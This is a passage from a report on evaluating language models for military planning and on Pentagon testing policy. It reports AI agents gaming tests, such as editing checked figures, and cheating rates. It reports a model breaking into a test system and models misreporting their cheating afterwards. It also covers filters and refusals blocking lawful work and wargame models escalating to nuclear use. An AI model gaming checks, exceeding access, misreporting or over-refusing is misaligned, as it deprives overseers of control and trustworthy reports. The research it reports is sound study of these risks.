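*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) is the published test closest to real staff work. It covers mission analysis, the stage at which a staff reads everything it has and defines the problem before anyone proposes a solution. The test gave twenty language models ten invented crises. Each crisis came with ten to twelve documents, some of them unconfirmed or contradictory, totalling up to about 40,000 words. The models had to write a brief of at most 3,000 words.

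Planning experts wrote 1,257 requirements for grading the briefs, more than twice the number of rules in MYCIN. In one scenario, American forces protect civilians in Cuba while Washington also orders plans for regime change. A good brief should point out the tension between these two aims and the need to keep them separate. Another language model graded the briefs, and it agreed with a panel of four planners at least as well as the planners agreed with one another.

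The best model got 62 percent of the items right. Across the 16 models in the main comparison, briefs met 58 percent of the requirements when a single document stated the answer, 49 percent when the model had to combine several facts, and 33 percent when it had to infer a judgment that no document stated. The models were good at carrying forward constraints (72 percent) but poor at working out what the commander would need to know before deciding (31 percent). *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test based on military doctrine, similarly found that models identified facts more reliably than they weighed competing values.

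About 60 percent of the missed requirements were omissions, and fewer than 2 percent were incorrect or unsupported statements, though the sorting method left 28 percent unclassified. The frigate system had a different weakness, because it had no way to represent drinking water. A language model can discuss water at length and still leave it out of a brief. An officer who asks about water can get a sensible answer, but has to think of the question first. Omissions are hard to notice in a fluent brief because every sentence in it may be true.

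Each brief also contained three to five of the mistakes on a list the planners had drawn up, such as treating a moderately confident claim about who was responsible as confirmed fact. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest of these mistakes but ranked fifth for covering what the planners wanted. A staff choosing a model would have to decide whether avoiding these mistakes matters more than coverage.

The score of 62 percent does not show that the models failed, because Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no briefs by human staffs for comparison. MYCIN's score of 65 percent looked poor until Stanford's specialists scored no better. The length limit also lowered the models' scores somewhat, since 3,000 words leaves only about 25 words for each requirement. But lack of space does not explain why the models were weakest at looking ahead, because this was also true in the briefs that stayed below the limit.

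Claude Fable 5.1 failed in a way that no expert system did when its content filter cut off all its briefs on one crisis and four out of five on another, mid-sentence and without explanation. *ARMOR 2025* likewise found that some models refused lawful requests, while others invented rules to justify an action. A developer could relax the filter for a military customer, but the customer would then need to test the relaxed version separately.

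### Asking the same question twice

The frigate system would output "ready, 0.84" every time it received the same facts. A language model usually picks each fragment of text partly at random, so two officers who type the same question can get different advice.

Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) measured how inconsistent language models' advice is in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*. They described a crisis over Taiwan to five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and asked what the American president should do. They collected 20 answers at a time and compared every pair on a scale from 0, for identical texts, to about 1, for unrelated ones. Replacing words in a text with synonyms typically gave a score of 0.08 and changing its meaning gave 0.37, so they treated 0.25 or more as a real difference. All five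 models scored above 0.25.

The researchers then removed the random element from four of the models and reworded the question without changing its meaning. The answers became more alike, but still differed more than paraphrases of one another would.

The scores may exaggerate how much the answers differ in practice. One pair of GPT-4 answers scored 0.73, yet both recommended diplomacy through the United Nations. One also recommended repairing a damaged destroyer, and the other recommended a hotline and $200 million for defenses, but a president could have done all of these things.

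*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models by having them choose from a short list of options. Each model answered every question five times, with the options in a new order each time, for about 380,000 answers in total. In the questions on escalation, the options ranged from doing nothing to using nuclear weapons. Models chose the same option all five times on only 43 percent of these questions, ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek's model to 72 percent for Gemini. On 24 percent, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

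Five matching answers is a demanding standard. A model that gave its usual answer to each question about 85 percent of the time would meet it on roughly 44 percent of questions. There is also no human comparison, and officers asked the same question on five different days might not always give the same answer. Consistency does not guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers.

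The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. The models chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers for North Korea and about 10 percent for the United States. Some of that gap may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. Adding two sentences, one about a threat to the state's survival and one raising a strategic nuclear strike, made three of the eight models significantly more likely to choose a nuclear option, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

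Variation in a model's answers can be useful if officers see it. Shrivastava and colleagues note that inconsistent answers can be a sign of low confidence. Software could ask a model the same question five times and show where the answers differ, which would warn a staff that the advice is unreliable. Repeating a question to the frigate system would not have given this warning, because its figure of 0.84 was wrong but never changed.

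### Simulated crises and real staff work

The idea that language models are dangerously aggressive comes mainly from wargames. Jensen and colleagues sum up two from 2024. In one, most models escalated conflicts between invented nations and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. In the other, which simulated a confrontation between the United States and China, the models could be more aggressive than human experts.

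In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in between 64 and 86 percent of its games. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in every game with a deadline, but in only 17 percent of games without one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

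A model playing a head of state in a contest with a winner and a loser has a reason to escalate that a staff adviser lacks. Real staffs also consult allies, ask for more information and hear objections from colleagues. Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed options in a sample of questions. The models did so in 19 percent of answers on escalation, usually proposing a combination of options or attaching conditions.

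In a test closer to planning, *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. At worst, small models of the kind that could run on portable equipment broke the laws of war in nearly 70 percent of the legal tests, while the leading commercial models mostly complied. Performance also fell sharply when information was missing. A unit cut off from its network might have only a small model, so good results from a large model would be weak evidence of the quality of advice the unit would get.

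| Study | What the models did | Models | Resemblance to staff work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrivastava and colleagues | Advised a president in free text | Five from 2023 and 2024, since replaced | Some, but with one short description to work from |
| Payne | Played rival heads of state | Three, since replaced by newer versions | Little |
| Jensen and colleagues | Chose from two to five options | Eight, mostly replaced by newer versions | Little |
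| Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues | Wrote a brief from a set of documents | Twenty, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 | Close, but without colleagues or follow-up questions |

Even GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had newer versions by December 2026, so the wargames are weak evidence about the advice an officer would get today. But they show that giving a model a role or a deadline can change its behavior a great deal, so testers need to try several roles and deadlines.

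### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An officer who typed WHY into a program like MYCIN saw a rule that the program was using. A language model can also produce an explanation, which is usually easier to read. But the model generates it the same way as any other text, so the explanation may not describe how the model arrived at its answer.

To test whether a language model's written reasoning faithfully reflects how it reached its answer, researchers add a hint to the question. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that in a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, models trained to reason step by step mentioned the hint less than 20 percent of the time. These models were still more faithful than models without such training.

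Suppose the background documents mention that the commander likes the northern route. The model recommends that route and cites its good roads and forest cover. An officer checks the roads and the forest and finds both as described, but does not learn that the model chose the route because of the commander's preference and would otherwise have recommended the southern one.

A language model's stated reasoning is more trustworthy on some tasks than on others. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that the reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. A model probably does need it for a long calculation of fuel and distances. On easier questions, a model may settle on an answer early and keep writing reasons. *Lie to Me* (2026) adds that models can appear faithful while leaving out key factors, and that this varies sharply between model families.

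Language models are not clearly becoming more open. Patience reports that OpenAI's own documentation for GPT-6 Astra records a decline in how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning.

Expert systems of the 1980s could give faithful explanations of their reasoning, but these could not reveal a missing rule or a wrong entry in the database. With either kind of system, officers do better to check the evidence than the argument. A language model can help by citing the document and paragraph behind each claim, although the citations will not reveal claims it has left out.

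Written reasoning is useful for more than explanation. Li and colleagues found that models broke the law less often when they had to reason in writing before making a recommendation.

### Passing the test without doing the task

Expert systems could not game a test. When a 1980s demonstration made a system look better than it was, people had arranged it, as when Martin Marietta rehearsed its vehicle on the demonstration track. A language model working as an agent, able to run programs and change files, may find a way to game a test without human help. For example, an agent asked for an air plan that passes an automatic fuel check could change the fuel figure that the check reads instead of shortening the route.

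The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures how often this happens by running 20 models through 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The figures for Claude Fable 5.2 and the last two models in the table come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

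| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 percent |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 percent |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0 percent |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6 percent |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9 percent |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8 percent |

These results come from the newest models covered here, and they give some grounds for optimism because some of the most capable models had the lowest rates of cheating. AISI likewise found that cheating in its cybersecurity tests did not rise with capability, and concluded that training methods matter a great deal. But the scenarios are ordinary computer tasks, so the percentages do not measure how often a model would cheat on a battle plan. A model that only drafts text for an officer also has fewer ways to cheat than one that can edit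 files.

Every model in AISI's analysis tried to cheat at least some of the time. One was given a task that a setup error had made impossible, and it ran code on an outside service to try to break into AISI's test system. When AISI questioned the models afterwards, they called their actions wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating. AISI does not assume that the models meant to deceive anyone, but either way, an officer cannot rely on asking a model whether it followed the rules.

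How often agents cheat also depends on their instructions and on what other agents have done. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. When the instructions said that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated. After an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, 34 percent still cheated. A headquarters that uses several agents on one plan therefore can't assume that their mistakes are independent.

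### What a score says about the next version

If the frigate system's developers added a rule on drinking water, they could list exactly what had changed. The new rule might interact badly with an old one, but most earlier test results would still be useful. Retraining a language model can change billions of weights, so earlier results may not apply to the new version. Jensen and colleagues therefore limit their findings to the versions they tested, and the spread among Google's models in Gray Swan's results suggests that a developer's name is a poor guide to how any one of its models will perform.

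Even a single version of a model can get very different scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on a reasoning benchmark with the benchmark organization's software and 99.9 percent with OpenAI's, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Fortune (2026) found that the score OpenAI had published for a competitor's model fell by almost ten points within three hours and had partly recovered by the next day. A score measures a particular combination of model, instructions and surrounding software, so it may no longer apply once the Pentagon changes the model an officer uses.

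Language models are far easier to test repeatedly than the expert systems of the 1980s were. Lockheed's cockpit system was too slow in 1988 for thousands of trials, whereas Jensen and colleagues collected hundreds of thousands of answers for one study. The hard part now is deciding which answers are good. Nobody could do that for Jensen's nuclear scenarios, and experts had to write out more than a thousand requirements before the mission briefs could be graded.

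Large numbers of successful trials also prove less if a model behaves differently when it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on cases in which the model reasons about how people will grade or reward it, and warns there that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

Test questions can also become less reliable over time. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues kept their scenarios off the internet until they had tested the models, then published the scenarios and the grading criteria. Developers could now train on them, deliberately or by accident, so a higher score next year would be weaker evidence of better planning. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to prevent this, but outsiders cannot check whether the items are fair.

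## How military decision support is tested and overseen now

In the United States, the Pentagon's strictest testing rules apply to weapons, and it is unclear how far they apply to software that only advises the people using those weapons. A program that ranks targets for an officer may have to meet the same standards as a missile or only the department's general principles for AI, depending on whether officials consider it part of a weapon system. Since 2025, the Pentagon's leaders have halved the staff of the office that independently checks major systems, and they want new AI models in use within a month of release.

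### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The main rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It covers autonomous weapons, which once activated can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Both must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...".

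Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons also need a legal review, trained operators and realistic tests, including tests against an enemy who adapts. For most autonomous weapons, three senior officials must approve each one before formal development, and three must approve it again before it is fielded. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior officials' review in cases of urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from that review, as are some defensive systems supervised by an operator, which appear to include a Patriot battery in automatic mode.

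The directive does not apply to systems "that are not weapon systems", so it presumably does not cover a planning aid such as TEMPLAR. But its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes functions that point out possible targets to operators and prioritize selected targets. Maven does both, and an officer can order a strike from the same screen. A lawyer could therefore argue that Maven is part of a weapon system, or that it is a shared map and database and many of its 100,000 users never choose a target. The directive does not settle the question because it relies on the Pentagon's dictionary to define "weapon system".

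| Kind of system | Who has to approve or check it | What they have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Three senior officials, twice, unless an exemption or waiver applies | Human judgment over force, legality, and reliability under realistic conditions |
| Weapon that suggests or ranks targets for an operator | The military service that owns it | The same testing standards, without the senior review |
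| Advisory software outside any weapon system | Nobody under this directive | General AI principles |
| Any major acquisition program | The independent test office as well | Results from operational tests |

### The independent test office

By law, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees operational tests of the Pentagon's largest programs. According to the Project On Government Oversight's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, these tests are meant to show whether a weapon will be useful in combat, not just whether it meets its technical specifications. The office is therefore responsible for validation as well as verification. The services run most of the tests, and the office gives a second opinion.

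Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts to the Pentagon's operational testing office on 27 May 2025. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), justified the cuts by citing an internal review that had found redundant and non-essential work. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) reported that the office would shrink from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members. Former officials told Defense One that the office's second opinions might get worse but safety might not suffer. The Project On Government Oversight says the office also lost its authority to hire the contractors who had filled gaps in its expertise.

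GAO, which audits for Congress, examined the results a year later in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The office's authorized civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The number of programs it oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. That is about three programs per civilian post before the cuts and four after them. The figure would have been nearly six if the office had kept all 265 programs, so it avoided most of the extra load by overseeing fewer. GAO gives several reasons for the shorter list, and the staff cuts may not account for all of it.

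The list matters for advisory AI because the office has a firm legal duty only toward major programs. GAO asks whether Congress should explicitly require the office to oversee classified programs and those the Pentagon buys through a faster route. AI software could well be in either group. The office's resources may also shrink again, since the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

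### The AI office and the 2026 strategy

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office is responsible for detailed guidance on testing AI. Under Directive 3000.09, this includes guidance on how to test AI in weapons and how to write requirements that testers can check. The office also works from five principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020 for all its AI, including advisory software. Under one of them, an AI capability should have "explicit, well-defined uses" and be tested for those uses throughout its life.

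That principle suits a program such as TEMPLAR, which only planned air missions. It is much harder to apply to a language model, because an officer can ask it about fuel, the law of war or an enemy's intentions. The Pentagon could approve a model for a few named tasks and test those, but officers could still ask it other questions unless the software blocked them.

The priorities changed in January 2026, when the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, issued a new AI strategy. In it, Hegseth lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate, and writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not in a statute. The AI office must get the latest commercial models to users within 30 days of public release and bring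 all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy.

The strategy still calls for testing through continuous experiments in the field, for which the AI office is to set criteria. But Directive 3000.09 is a department policy, not a law, so the board could presumably waive parts of it. Hegseth said in a speech that the department now treats barriers such as testing as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

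President Trump reinforced the policy in June with a memorandum directing the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. Kane and Chaudhry point out that assurance, meaning evidence that AI is reliable and controllable, is one of the memorandum's four pillars, but that the memorandum neither assigns the work to an office nor funds it. They also report that the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority projects. One of them, Agent Network, is developing AI agents for battle management and decision support.

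### What Congress has asked for

The House Armed Services Committee has made the clearest attempt to bring advisory software under the weapons rules. Its draft of the 2027 defense bill would require the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09, or write new guidelines, for AI that supports, recommends or "materially" influences decisions about the use of force. The text specifically includes planning, target development and the choice of weapons. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a research group, calls this a "big change". The proposal suggests that the current directive does not cover such software.

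Clark argues that new rules are needed because ordinary planning involves many people with different expertise, who check one another as they work, and software that takes over several of their jobs removes some of those checks. Bill Bender, a former chief information officer of the Air Force, also wants Congress involved, but he expects it will be hard to loosen the rules quickly enough as the technology improves.

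The Senate committee's draft, finished on 10 June, would write the directive's review process into law, putting it beyond the reach of the Barrier Removal Board. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would also require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and would create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. It would give the independent test office, which the Pentagon wants to shrink, the added job of making sure that systems work against adaptive enemies. The committee largely supports military AI and wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of it. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to put strong safeguards in the final bill.

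The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a separate hearing on 16 September 2026. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, none of whom represented the Pentagon. Witnesses thought human approval might not be enough to keep people in control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The air-defense accidents support that concern. The commission is not one of the committees that write the defense bill, and its hearing placed no new duty on anyone.

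Some allies have rules that extend beyond weapons. Britain's Ministry of Defence issued a directive in 2024, JSP 936, that covers AI throughout defense. It applies to a planning aid whether or not the aid counts as a weapon system, although a broader rule is not necessarily stricter. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects users cannot predict. It accepts that software can help commanders make decisions, but insists that people must make the judgments the law requires. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for United Nations talks, lists the judgments that AI now affects, including the choice of target, the amount of force and the importance given to likely civilian casualties.

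### Limits set by suppliers

A company that sells a language model can restrict its use by contract and can also train the model to refuse certain requests. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, which prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The January strategy required officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract within 180 days, which made a conflict likely. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. In early March he declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days.

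Two courts have since ruled differently under different legal provisions. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* that a federal judge in California found in August that the designation was "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in the parallel case. Huamani (2026) writes in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the Pentagon can therefore continue to remove Claude and bar its use in defense work.

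Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch.

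The majority accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorized. Any supplier can change how a model behaves through an update, deliberately or by accident, and a buyer who does not retest each version may not find out until the model refuses a request or answers it badly.

Supplier limits would do little to improve the quality of advice. Anthropic's terms included its two restrictions when Palantir put Claude into Maven. They allowed this use because an officer who approves each target is not conducting autonomous warfare. An officer could respect both restrictions and still approve a strike on a school because of an old database entry. Under an "any lawful use" contract, the Pentagon has to rely on its own rules and tests to prevent such errors.

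### Current practice against the 1980s record

Seven testing practices would have exposed many of the faults in the systems of the 1980s, and did where they were used. The table compares each one with the current rules and with what is publicly known about current practice.

| Practice | Current rules | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Measures fixed in advance | Testable requirements for weapons. The 2026 strategy adds speed, usage and "mission impact" | No published pass mark for Maven |
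| Comparison with a human staff | Not required by Directive 3000.09 | The Air Force's DASH trials made one |
| Parallel running on live data | Realistic tests required for weapons, but not parallel running | Experiments with operators in the field |
| Testers independent of the developer | Test office for major programs | Half the civilian posts of May 2025. The Air Force judged its own DASH trials |
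| Deception and degraded data | Required for weapons | DASH 3 did not fully simulate weather |
| Retesting after each update | Required for weapons | Target of 30 days for new models |
| Records of each decision | Auditable technology and data for weapons | No published findings on the Minab strike |

Directive 3000.09 therefore already contains a good part of what the 1980s record recommends. Advisory software may simply fall outside it.

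The strategy's measures are a weak point. Under the strategy, officials will decide future funding mainly on how much people use an AI system and on its "mission impact", which the strategy does not define. Maven would do very well on usage, since its number of users doubled in nine months. But people can use a system heavily because they trust it too much, as some of Central Command's staff reportedly did before the Minab strike. A feature that held back doubtful targets could lower a system's scores for speed. Mission impact would be a better measure if it counted wrong recommendations and the time people spent correcting them.

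Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress in May that Maven had cut the time needed to coordinate targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours. Like the hours FRESH saved, this is evidence that the work got faster, but it doesn't show that decisions improved.

**Live data.** The strategy's plan to put AI in operators' hands and collect feedback within days is close to how the Navy built FRESH, but the Navy isolated its test bed from the fleet. A field experiment during a war has no such barrier unless somebody builds one, for instance by showing a new model's recommendations only to evaluators.

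An advisory system needs to be tested against deception and poor data, including dummy vehicles, missing reports and old database entries. Testers could take a list of real military sites, secretly add 25 former military sites that are now schools or clinics, and count how many of the 25 get through to final approval. This would test the software and the people together. If five got through, the measured rate would be 20 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 41 percent, so testers would have to repeat the exercise many times.

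For weapons, Directive 3000.09 requires new tests after a change, to confirm that "critical safety features have not been degraded". It requires automated tools wherever feasible and leaves the independent test office to direct much of the work. Harper's report on Maven suggests another reason to retest. In it, Stanley praises how military units "reconstruct" the targeting process to improve it. A test of the old process would then be weak evidence about the new one, even if the software had not changed.

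Testing every month is possible but takes a lot of people. If testers run 3,000 cases of one planning task and none fails, they can show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If an officer needs 20 minutes to judge each answer, that takes 1,000 hours, or four weeks' work for six or seven officers. If all eight companies now cleared for the Pentagon's most secret networks released a model in the same month, judging the answers would take about 50 officers. The independent test office has 45 civilian posts for all its programs.

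Investigators could reconstruct the *Vincennes* shootdown because Aegis had recorded the data its computers held. For a language model, a useful record would include the exact version, the officer's question, the documents the model received, its answer, and what the officer changed before approving it. Investigators could not rely on asking the question again, because the answer may differ and the supplier may have replaced that version. The Senate committee's draft would require the data and logic behind target selection, but the model's written reasoning would be a poor substitute for the logic, since it may leave out what decided the answer.

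### The case for speed and continuous testing

Hegseth's strategy rests on a reasonable argument. Rivals are adopting the same technology, and an army that updates its software faster than the enemy can adapt has an advantage. If each new model is better than the last, a six-month test leaves officers with worse advice during that time. Delay can also kill people, as it did at Dhahran, where the corrected Patriot software arrived a day late.

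Developers also learn from how a system is used. FRESH improved because officers kept telling its developers what was wrong, while TEMPLAR's developers got much less feedback. Kane and Chaudhry criticize the current policy, but they agree that many of the barriers the Pentagon removed should have gone long ago. They also think that testing a system once and then using it indefinitely no longer makes sense for models that do many tasks and change constantly.

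They reply that the Pentagon has sped up adoption without building the capacity to evaluate what it adopts. It has approved more suppliers without a matching increase in evaluators, lawyers or test equipment. They expect this to slow adoption eventually, because officers who do not know how a model fails will learn to distrust it and work around it. That is plausible for some officers, but others may keep trusting it, which would be worse.

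Learning by use also depends on someone noticing the mistakes. Officers could check FRESH's advice by calling the ship, but an officer who strikes the wrong building may never find out that it was the wrong one, and the developer may not either. Fast updates are therefore much easier to justify for logistics and scheduling than for target lists.

Several proposals would replace one-time testing with continuous testing. Directive 3000.09 already requires the services to monitor fielded weapons for changes in the system or its operating environment that call for new tests. The Senate committee's repository would collect failures and near misses, so that a problem found by one unit could become a test case for all the others. GAO raises the possibility of a Pentagon repository for digital test data, which a contractor now manages. Shared data would let evaluators compare a new version with earlier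 ones instead of starting again.

Monthly tests would take evaluators less time if the Pentagon ran the approved model and its successor in parallel on the same live requests. Officers would see only the approved model's answers, and evaluators would compare the two sets. If both models recommended the same action in 2,700 of 3,000 cases, evaluators could judge the other 300 in 100 hours, instead of spending 1,000 hours on all 3,000. They would still have to check a sample of the matching answers against outside evidence, such as recent satellite pictures, because two models that use the same outdated database are likely to make the same mistake.
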